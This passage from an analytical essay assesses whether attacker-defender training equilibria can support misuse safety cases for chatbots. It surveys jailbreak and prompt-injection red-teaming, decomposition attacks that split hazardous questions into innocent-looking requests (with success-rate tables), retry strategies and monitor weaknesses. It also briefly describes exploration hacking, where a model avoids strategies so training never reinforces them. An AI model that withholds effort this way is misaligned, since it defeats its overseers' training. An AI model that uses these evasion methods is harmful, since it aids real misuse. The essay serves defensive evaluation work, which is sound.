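3. The error rate stays low in deployment, because the company keeps training the agent through debate while it works.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The argument for the claim about training has three parts. First, a proof would show that an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists. Second, shrinking gains from further training and roughly reasonable-looking outputs would show that training had settled at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either model. The third part is that this local equilibrium is also approximately global, which the evidence does not establish.

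Algorithms can quickly find the equilibrium in games small enough to write out as a table. Debate is not such a game, so Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence that debate training will reach the equilibrium. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck before reaching the global equilibrium. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. To rule this out, they want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, but they do not yet know how to get a robust one. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

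One proposed way to detect exploration hacking is to hold one debater fixed, train the other further, and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. Poker and Go researchers used essentially this test to measure exploitability, and in Go it exposed large weaknesses in programs that had seemed unbeatable.

A misuse case also could not rely on the sketch's most forgiving assumption, that occasional errors are tolerable. The assumption is reasonable for the research agent because it works in an offline datacentre that the company regularly resets, and it would need many bad actions to do serious damage. The error rate is an average over the questions that researchers ask. Someone misusing a chatbot chooses the questions, so a defender that fails on one prompt in a million can fail every time for a person who has found that prompt.

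### Claim 1: training reached a global equilibrium

Let $x$ be the defender's weights, $y$ the attacker's weights and $u(x,y)$ the attacker's payoff. At a local equilibrium, the attacker cannot gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by moving its weights a distance of at most $\delta$:

$$u(x,y') \ \le\ u(x,y) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{whenever } \lVert y'-y\rVert \le \delta.$$

At a local equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by making a small change to its weights. A global equilibrium requires this for changes of any size. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it can stop at a local equilibrium that is not global. For example, an attacker might succeed 2% of the time by rewording requests and do worse after any small change to its weights, even though an attacker with very different weights would succeed 60% of the time by translating the requests.

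Theory gives little reason to assume that a long enough run will reach the global equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that when $\delta$ is large, an equilibrium may not exist, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when players can mix freely among a finite list of options, but it does not help here because training has to find a single set of weights for each model.

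When $\delta$ is small enough, a local equilibrium always exists, but finding one is also hard. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when neither player's choices restrict the other's. Problems in PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game, always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them. When a single model trains to reduce its errors, the error measures progress and falls at each step. Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed that training two opponents has no such measure in general, which fits the common observation that the two sides cycle.

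These results are for the worst case, and the game between a chatbot and its attacker may be easier. They don't show that any particular run failed, but a developer who claims that a run succeeded needs evidence from that run.

The published theorems do not show that training reaches the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe their theorem as "not a guarantee of convergence", and Wen and colleagues also make their result conditional on reaching the equilibrium. The Self-RedTeam runs stopped after 200 training steps, which took two to four hours on four GPUs. Liu and colleagues cite the defender's harmlessness rate, which settled near 100% during training, as a sign that training was heading towards the safe region. However, the rate also settled near 100% for the defender trained on fixed attacks, which was less robust.

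A training record can also look steady because the run ended too early. In Wallace and colleagues' study of self-play at OpenAI, simple attacks appeared near the start, but some of the strongest and most complex ones, including attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, emerged only later. Anyone who had stopped the run early would have seen no sign of them.

### The circular check

To confirm that the attacker's side is at equilibrium, a checker has to show that no other attacker would do noticeably better against this defender:

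$$\max_{y'} u(x,y') \ \le\ u(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the payoff of the strongest possible attacker, which is the attacker red-teamers are trying to find. The theorem does not shorten the search for attacks, because a reviewer must know this payoff to confirm the equilibrium, and a reviewer who knew it could put it straight into the safety case without mentioning equilibrium.

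Suppose the training attacker succeeds 3% of the time, and an outside red team using other methods does no better. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the reviewer has learned only that two searches found no attack strategy that beats the defender more than 3% of the time. The reviewer would have learned the same thing if nobody had modelled the contest as a game.

A developer could avoid the circularity by proving that the training procedure always ends near equilibrium, so that nobody needs to inspect the result. Such proofs exist for games that fit in a table, like limit poker, but the hardness results make a general proof for neural networks unlikely. The developer could also restrict the inputs until exhaustive search becomes possible, as in the example of a form with 10,000 possible inputs. Neither approach currently works for a general chatbot.

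The claim is much easier to refute than to confirm, because one attack within the rules of the game that clearly beats the training attacker would refute it. Outsiders, most plausibly a government body such as AISI, could look for such an attack if they had a lot of computation and the developer gave them the frozen defender, the training attacker and the game's code. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had, so the best available checker may be another trained attacker, which few organisations besides the developer can afford to build. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not explore.

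### Claim 2: the game includes the real attackers

Outsiders can check this claim using only the written rules of the game and a description of the attackers the safety case covers. They list what real attackers can do, cross out whatever the game allows, and test the defender on the rest.

Current methods leave many attacks out of the game. AdvGame's training left out machine-optimised strings, and Self-RedTeam's game leaves out attacks spread over a conversation. Self-RedTeam also capped texts at 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words), which excluded very long prompts. GPT-Red's game is richer, with several turns in some settings and images in others, but GPT-Red can edit only one designated part of what the defender sees. Its game therefore doesn't cover an attacker who controls several web pages that the same agent visits.

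A developer can add any move the game leaves out, but a larger game is harder to search, which weakens the claim that training reached equilibrium. With narrow rules, an approximate equilibrium may be credible but irrelevant to most attackers. Allowing any text in any language over any number of turns would make the equilibrium relevant, but nobody could tell whether training had come close to it.

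In theory, a game that allows any text includes attack methods that nobody has invented yet. But researchers train the attacker from a particular starting model, with particular seeds and instructions, so it may never try anything like them.

### Claim 3: the judge's scores track real harm

A developer can measure a judge's ordinary mistakes by asking experts to grade a sample of answers, including answers that outside attackers obtained. Another check is to swap judges. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with the classifier WildGuard as judge and another with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard. The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures, which suggests that the gains do not come from exploiting one judge's quirks. But two classifiers can make the same mistakes, and in the safety tests the classifier saw only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so it would have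 missed any harmful material after that point.

Better judging of single answers cannot fix a larger problem. A person can assemble harmful help from answers that are each innocent. The game requires a safe score for every exchange,

$$r(x_i, y_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for each } i,$$

where $x_i$ is now a prompt and $y_i$ the answer to it. The safety case needs a limit on $H(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, the harm that someone can do with all the answers together. The first condition does not imply the second. A defender at a perfect equilibrium would answer every one of the innocent requests, and the judge would be right to approve each answer.

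Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for this kind of misuse. Their example is the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He reportedly used ChatGPT beforehand, but he asked factual questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking how to build a bomb.

Their test needs questions that a safe model refuses, that a weak model cannot answer, and that a strong model could answer if it were willing. They had a strong model generate 4,800 hazardous multiple-choice questions and filtered them in three steps. They first kept the questions on which several strong models without tight safeguards agreed on the answer, then the ones safety-trained models refused, and finally the ones weak models usually got wrong. About 1% survived, leaving 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

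The simulated attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong, well-protected one. The weak model breaks each question into harmless-looking parts, puts them to the strong model and combines the answers. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with this method, by asking directly, and with the best of four jailbreak methods.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into innocent-looking requests |
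|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the question outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that was hardest to jailbreak. If attacker-defender training succeeds in making jailbreaks harder, it gives attackers more reason to split their requests, and its own measurements will not show when they do.

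The numbers come from only 50 multiple-choice questions, so guessing earns some marks, and the correct answers rest on agreement between models. Answering a question correctly is also far from completing a weapon, and developers have since released much newer models. However, the weakness does not depend on the details of these models, because a more careful model would still have good reason to answer an innocent question.

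Monitoring is the natural remedy, but a monitor that checks one request at a time has little information to judge by. Brown and colleagues measured detectors by the chance that they rank a harmful request above a harmless one, where random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After extra training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar result for harmful tasks that AI agents carry out. Three guard models, shown the pieces of 253 such tasks without their context, labelled about 97% of the pieces benign.

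Brown and colleagues did better by keeping each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 of them, and having a larger model read them together. This raised one detector's score from 0.71 to 0.86, though attackers who mixed in many ordinary requests could still cause a lot of false alarms. A ranking score also doesn't show how serious a problem those alarms are. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, a company can realistically stop only a small share of its ordinary traffic, so a key figure is how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a monitor that catches 80% of attackers and flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 1,250 innocent users for each attacker it catches.

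Monitoring a user's history also assumes that the company knows which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without this knowledge, the company's records may be identical whether one person or several unrelated people sent the requests, so no rule based on those records can tell the two cases apart. They recommend measures such as reliable identity checks and a cost for opening new accounts. Those measures are not part of the game, so a safety case would have to support them separately.

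Outside experts can check how well the judge grades single answers, but only the developer has the user histories needed to check for harm assembled across many requests.

### Claim 4: the game used the deployed system

The claim that the product uses the same defender that was trained is the easiest to verify. An auditor with access can compare the model version, system instructions, sampling settings and tools used in training with those in the product. But the claim can easily stop being true, since any later training or patch produces a different defender.

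Even a difference in sampling temperature could change a safety result. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam at temperature 1, where the model chooses each word at random according to its probabilities. They ran the safety tests at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable word and so gives essentially the same answer every time. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 20 at temperature 1 could pass every test at temperature 0. The GPT-5.6 tests used roughly the model's high-reasoning setting, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaves for users who choose a faster mode.

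The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer can justify a small mismatch between test and deployment. In deployment, the developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it also patches whenever a red-teamer has had three requests fulfilled. This makes the tested system harder to attack than the deployed one, at least for someone making many requests a day. The developer justifies the difference by citing experts who judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A reviewer can examine this judgement, and would have to reject the test if it were wrong.

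Even with identical settings, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Clymer and colleagues argue that this is not a concern for misuse, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Their evidence dates from 2024, so a developer would need new evidence for the model it is about to release.

### Claim 5: retries do not defeat the defence

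If each attempt independently succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A developer could support the claim with a low enough rate, bans that limit the number of attempts, or both. Bans depend on identity checks, as does detecting split requests.

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to get a harmful answer, which is not true. Suppose one request in 100 gets a harmful answer on 10% of attempts and the others never do. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, only about 1% of requests will have gotten one, not the 63% the formula predicts. The vulnerable request has about a 65% chance of getting one within ten attempts. Using the average therefore overstates how many requests will eventually get a harmful answer and understates how quickly the most vulnerable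 ones will. Someone who can reach the same harm through several requests will look for the most vulnerable one.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured how much attack success rates vary between requests by retrying refused requests with random alterations on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli set the strength of the alterations so that typical attempts succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted distribution implies that about 95% of requests have success rates between 0.04% and 41% per attempt. A formula fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted the results for up to 10,000 attempts well, so a developer may not need to run every attempt to estimate the risk. However, the formula covers only attackers who retry blindly. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned only from which requests the service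 blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 47.2% for one who stuck to a fixed plan.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes a related approach to whole deployments. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries the model will receive. This works if the test queries resemble future ones, an assumption that is reasonable for accidents but much less so for misuse, because attackers look for unusual queries.

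An outside tester can check the per-attempt rates if the developer allows thousands of attempts on each request. The tester should report results for each request, because an average would hide the worst ones. Only the developer can say how many attempts people make before they are banned.

### Claim 6: attackers do not improve after release

If the first five claims held exactly, this one would matter much less, since an equilibrium limits what any attacker can achieve within the rules of the game. In practice, evidence for the other claims comes from today's attackers, and it gets weaker as attackers get better.

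Attackers can improve even if the defended model stays the same. When Brown and colleagues improved the weak model that splits up the questions, the attack's success rate rose from 52.0% to 68.8% against o3 and from 45.3% to 50.6% against GPT-5. Anyone can make a similar improvement each time a better open model appears. Wallace and colleagues also expect that each more robust GPT model will help them train a stronger attacker. That is useful while the attacker stays inside the company, but it also shows that the strongest attacker may be ordinary a year later.

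Nobody can check a claim about future attackers at release, and no amount of testing beforehand will support it for long. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases for AI alignment, saying they are rarely used to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

A developer can instead make a weaker claim that has a chance of being true, namely that it will notice when attackers improve and respond before the risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues build their case this way, with continuous testing after release and a one-month limit on repairs. Outsiders can check such a claim against the developer's record, for example by reporting a new jailbreak and timing the response.

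## How much weight an equilibrium claim can carry

The argument from an equilibrium proof to the conclusion that a chatbot is hard to misuse depends on six claims, and a reviewer can check only some of them. To decide how much the proof should count, the reviewer has to combine their varying confidence in the six claims. Safety engineers have methods for this, but they have doubts about putting numbers on the result.

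### Soundness first, then confidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to write and review safety cases. The reviewer first checks whether the argument is sound, and only then considers how much confidence it deserves. In a sound argument, each group of narrower claims guarantees the claim above it. Where there is a gap, the developer must add the missing assumption as a separate claim with its own evidence. A theorem about equilibria suits this method because its premises are already explicit. But the step from the theorem to the deployed chatbot needs all six claims.

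Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite, so a reviewer should ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that decides whether each software test has passed, which engineers checked extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the check is no evidence that the program handles the new ones correctly, because the program would have done just as well in the check if it didn't.

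A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence misleading. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, such as the possibility that the attacker stopped improving only because its training got stuck. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a working jailbreak that obeys the rules of the game. The developer has to search for defeaters, record them, and either answer each one or knowingly accept the doubt that remains.

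Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method to an argument that a model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks more dangerous. They treat a claim with an unresolved defeater, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported, whatever probabilities the developer has assigned. Their checklist of defeaters includes circularity, where the evidence for a claim depends on the conclusion. The claim that training reached a global equilibrium comes close to being circular, because confirming it requires knowing how well the best possible attacker would do. A reviewer who followed the method strictly would stop there, before doing the arithmetic.

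Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to look for defeaters. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Six claims at 90%

A reviewer who goes on to the arithmetic has to distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare the two to a weather forecast. A forecaster can predict a sunny day and also know that such predictions come true 95% of the time. Similarly, "the best attacker succeeds on at most 3% of attempts" is a claim about a model, and confidence in that claim is a separate number. An exploitability figure is part of the claim and doesn't measure how far to trust it.

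Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all six are true is

$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%.$$

If the doubts never overlap, so that at most one claim is false in any possible situation, they add up, and confidence falls to

$$1 - 6 \times 0.1 = 40\%.$$

This is the lowest possible value. The highest is 90%, which applies if one underlying problem would make all six claims false at once.

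Some of the doubts overlap. Weak identity checks, for example, would undermine both the limit on retries and the detection of harmful requests split into innocent pieces. Other doubts trade off against each other. Narrow rules make it easier to believe that training came close to equilibrium but harder to believe that the game includes real attackers.

Overall confidence of 95% would require more than 99% confidence in each of the six claims. Barrett and colleagues got a similar result for a small part of a cyber safety case, about noticing a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Each of that part's seven components needed 99.3%. With more ordinary confidence levels, between 60% and 90% for the three main claims, the calculation that assumes independence gave 20% and the adding-up method gave zero. They expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim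 in that part, and the whole safety case would require more.

A confidence of 90% is far too high for the claim that training reached a global equilibrium, which no published run has shown. If a reviewer gives that claim 10% and keeps 90% for each of the others, the combined confidence is 6% if the claims are independent, and it can't exceed 10% however they are correlated. This is confidence in the argument, not the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be hard to misuse even if the argument fails.

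These figures also tend to fall when an argument is split into more steps, although splitting usually makes its weak points easier to find. The example misuse case by Clymer and colleagues has 11 claims at the ends of its branches. At 90% confidence in each, the overall figure is 31% if the claims are treated as independent and zero if the doubts are added up. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence, which found that all of them could give implausible results, and they mostly prefer labels such as low, medium and high.

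Barrett and colleagues suggest making the inputs more reproducible by having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. A reviewer could then rerun the exercise, but models trained on similar data may repeat the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to get right but that estimating them still improves a safety case. For an equilibrium claim, the arithmetic is most useful for showing where more evidence would help. Raising confidence in the other five claims from 90% to certainty would lift the 6% only to 10%.

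### What convergence adds to belief

A second calculation asks how much a reviewer should learn from a training run that appears to have converged. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{breakable})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and evidence with a ratio near 1 should barely change the odds. The table uses illustrative inputs and starts from even odds that a model is robust.

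| Evidence | Seen for robust models | Seen for breakable models | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the model is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training appears to converge | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| A serious red team fails | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Both, if independent | 76% | 16% | 4.75 | 83% |

Nearly every robust model appears to converge, but so do most breakable ones, so convergence raises a reviewer's belief that a model is robust only from 50% to 54%. It would take about eight independent pieces of evidence of that strength to match one red team's failure to break the model. Starting at 50% may also be generous, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. If the reviewer starts at 10%, convergence alone raises belief to 12%, and the red team's failure alone raises it to 31%.

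The red-team inputs can be justified. Suppose experts need an average of 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak in a "breakable" model and 360 hours in a "robust" one. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, they will find none in 80 hours for 20% of breakable models and 80% of robust ones. Doubling the test to 160 hours would raise belief that the model is robust to 94%. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, given the bug bounty results, so the developer should also test the red team itself. They could include models with weaknesses that other testers have already found, without telling the team which ones. Missing one in five of these within the allotted hours would support the 20% figure, but a weak team would miss more. The attacks in the original papers on the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested mostly failed, yet nearly all of those defences were breakable.

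Estimating the convergence inputs would take a larger study, in which researchers train many models with one method, record which runs appear to converge, and have a strong independent team attack every model. Nobody has published such a study. The known cases, such as MAGIC's defender and the Self-RedTeam defender trained on fixed attacks, suggest that convergence is common among breakable models.

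Even a fairly large study would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 16 of 20 breakable models appeared to converge, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 56% to 94%. Convergence would then raise belief to between 50% and 63%.

The developer would also have to report every run. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about software testing, where almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the earlier failures. If a poor training method appears to converge in one run in five, a developer who tries ten runs has an 89% chance of getting at least one that appears to converge.

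### Four jobs in the example case

Attacker-defender training produces both an equilibrium claim and a trained attacker, and the attacker is more useful to the safety case.

| Job | Part of the example case | Weight of the equilibrium claim | Weight of the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace red-team evidence | C2.2.1 and C2.3 | None for a free-text chatbot | Low by itself |
| Show that the red team was strong | C2.2.1.4 | None | Substantial, if it does well on defences with known weaknesses |
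| Extend results beyond the tested hours | The evasion curves under C2.2.1 | Low | Mostly as a warning |
| Show that patches generalise | C2.2.2 and C3 | None, because a patch changes the defender | Substantial, if it starts from the old attack |

An equilibrium claim can't replace red-team evidence. The uplift model requires an estimate of how long it takes to evade all the safeguards. A game between two models doesn't measure that time and leaves out most of the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, combines refusal training with classifiers, later checks on past activity and action against abusive accounts, but a training game for the model covers only the refusals. An equilibrium claim about one model also has little bearing on the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw those models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk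 requests. For a product so restricted that a developer can test every input, exhaustive testing could replace red-teaming, but the theorem would then be unnecessary.

Giving the human red team an automated attacker that few novices could build makes the red team's test more conservative, which strengthens claim C2.2.1.4. OpenAI has used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and improve its classifiers' coverage of them.

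The attacker from training is the wrong one to test the defender with, because the defender has learned to resist it. The developer should freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, preferably from a different starting model. The developer then has to check the new attacker's strength on other defences, including ones with known weaknesses, because its failure against this defender could also mean that its training stalled.

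Adding the new attacker could considerably strengthen the evidence that a model is robust. Suppose the human team misses 20% of breakable models and the new attacker misses half of those, so both fail against 10%. If both also fail against 72% of robust models, the likelihood ratio is 7.2. Starting from even odds, failure by both raises the probability that the model is robust to 88%, compared with 80% for the human team alone.

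The evasion cost curves extend beyond the red team's test. An 80-hour test covers only one-eighteenth of a misuse attempt that lasts 180 days at eight hours a day. A true bound on the attacker's success rate would limit how steeply the curve could rise after the test. But the evidence for such a bound comes from another search that also stopped at some point, so the developer would be using one extrapolation to support another.

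A long attacker run can still show that an extension is unsafe. In OpenAI's self-play study, some of the strongest attacks emerged late in training. If new kinds of attack are still appearing when the run ends, a flat red-team curve is probably misleading. A reviewer learns much less from a run that ends without new kinds of attack, because an attacker can stall and then recover. The example case partly avoids this problem by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak, and developers should keep that simulation whatever they believe about equilibrium.

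A patch produces a new defender, so an equilibrium claim about the old one no longer applies. The trained attacker can help test whether the patch generalises by starting from the attack that the patch is meant to stop. Suppose an attacker that knows the old method needed 20 queries to succeed before the patch. If it needs 25 afterwards, the patch has blocked little more than the original wording. If it needs 2,000, the patch has probably covered many variations. The developer should keep some kinds of attack out of the patch's training data, as OpenAI did with whole datasets for GPT-5.6, and have people as well as the attacker look for variations.

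### Attacks nobody has tried

The best argument for crediting an equilibrium claim is that only a bound can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Such coverage matters most when an attacker needs only a few answers from the model to cause harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby point to a technique that makes this argument sharper. Engineers can assign a probability to a system having no faults at all and use it to estimate the chance of long-run survival. Suppose a reviewer is 10% confident that a defender never gives a harmful answer. The chance that it survives any amount of attack is then at least 10%, however long the attack continues. Evidence from testing wears out. If every jailbreak rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after $T$ hours without a find, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

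$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of surviving another 9,000 is 10%, and it is lower for longer periods. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration put in 3,700 hours in a week, and at that rate they would reach 9,000 hours in about two and a half weeks. Beyond that point, the reviewer with 10% confidence in a perfect defender has a better guarantee than the testing record provides.

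This is a real advantage, but it is only a 10% chance of surviving, and no reviewer should approve a dangerous system on that basis. In the illustrative uplift model from the discussion of red-teaming, one set of safeguards left 0.0304 extra successes a year against a threshold of 0.02. A 10% chance that the defence is perfect would reduce the expected number to 0.0274, which still fails. The chance would have to be at least about 34% for the case to pass.

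In theory, then, an equilibrium claim could decide a marginal case. To raise a reviewer's probability that the defender is perfect from 10% to 34%, the evidence would have to be about 4.7 times as likely if the defender is perfect as if it is not. In the earlier example, apparent convergence was only 1.19 times as likely. The bound covers untried attacks only if training reached the right kind of equilibrium. Untried attacks are the main reason to doubt that it did, so calling the result a bound moves the uncertainty from the conclusion to that premise.

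### What reviewers ask for now

In their example, Clymer and colleagues follow the five steps in AISI's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. In the first two steps, the developer specifies the attacker and the harm, then describes the safeguards. For the third and fourth, they use red-teaming, the uplift model and policies for responding to new attacks. In the fifth, the developer combines the evidence in a safety case.

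The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also shapes what developers document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company explains how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks from the models it deploys.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on training, not misuse, arguing that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the whole path from training to release and relies on layers of defence: model alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after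 security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use them and again before release, and the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI rechecks the robustness of its most advanced models before release with an internal automated attack system. After release, OpenAI looks for misuse across several accounts, which could help it detect requests split between them.

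AISI and EU regulators are not known to have accepted an equilibrium result or an exploitability bound as evidence that a model is hard to misuse, and no published system card is known to use one this way. That may only be because nobody has submitted one. Developers instead cite evidence from tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques for making the model more robust to jailbreaks, but its evidence for the improvement comes from offline tests and from internal and external jailbreak attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists internal safety teams, external red teams, researcher access, bug bounties and exercises between attacking and defending teams as possible ways to test safeguards. Exercises between the two teams resemble the training game, but they produce a record of what the attackers managed to do.

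### What a developer would have to submit

For an equilibrium claim to count, a developer would have to give reviewers evidence that they could check or try to overturn:

1. The rules of the game, with a list of everything real attackers can do that the rules exclude, and separate evidence about each item.
2. The scoring weights, the judge's error rates as measured by experts, and the share of harmful answers that the theorem would still allow with those weights.
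3. A record of every training run, including abandoned ones, with a rule for when to stop that the developer fixed in advance.
4. The frozen defender, the attacker and the game's code, along with enough computation for an outside body to train its own attackers.
5. The success rates of several newly trained attackers on each harmful request, plotted against the computation they used. The developer should also show how those attackers did against defences with known weaknesses.
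6. A conversion from success rates to time, based on measured attempt rates, detection rates and the time needed to replace a banned account. It should cover long conversations and split requests.
7. A list of changes that would cancel the claim, such as a patch or new system instructions, and the tests that the developer will repeat after each one.
8. A countercase, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's term for a safety case that argues the opposite. A separate team should write it and gain from succeeding, and a single strong defeater is enough to prove its point.

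Most of this material would strengthen a misuse safety case even if the case never mentioned equilibrium. The items on new attackers and known weaknesses are the most valuable, because they would replace the guessed inputs in the likelihood calculation with measured ones. But to produce them, an outside body would need computation comparable to the developer's own attacker training, and it would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever the model changed.
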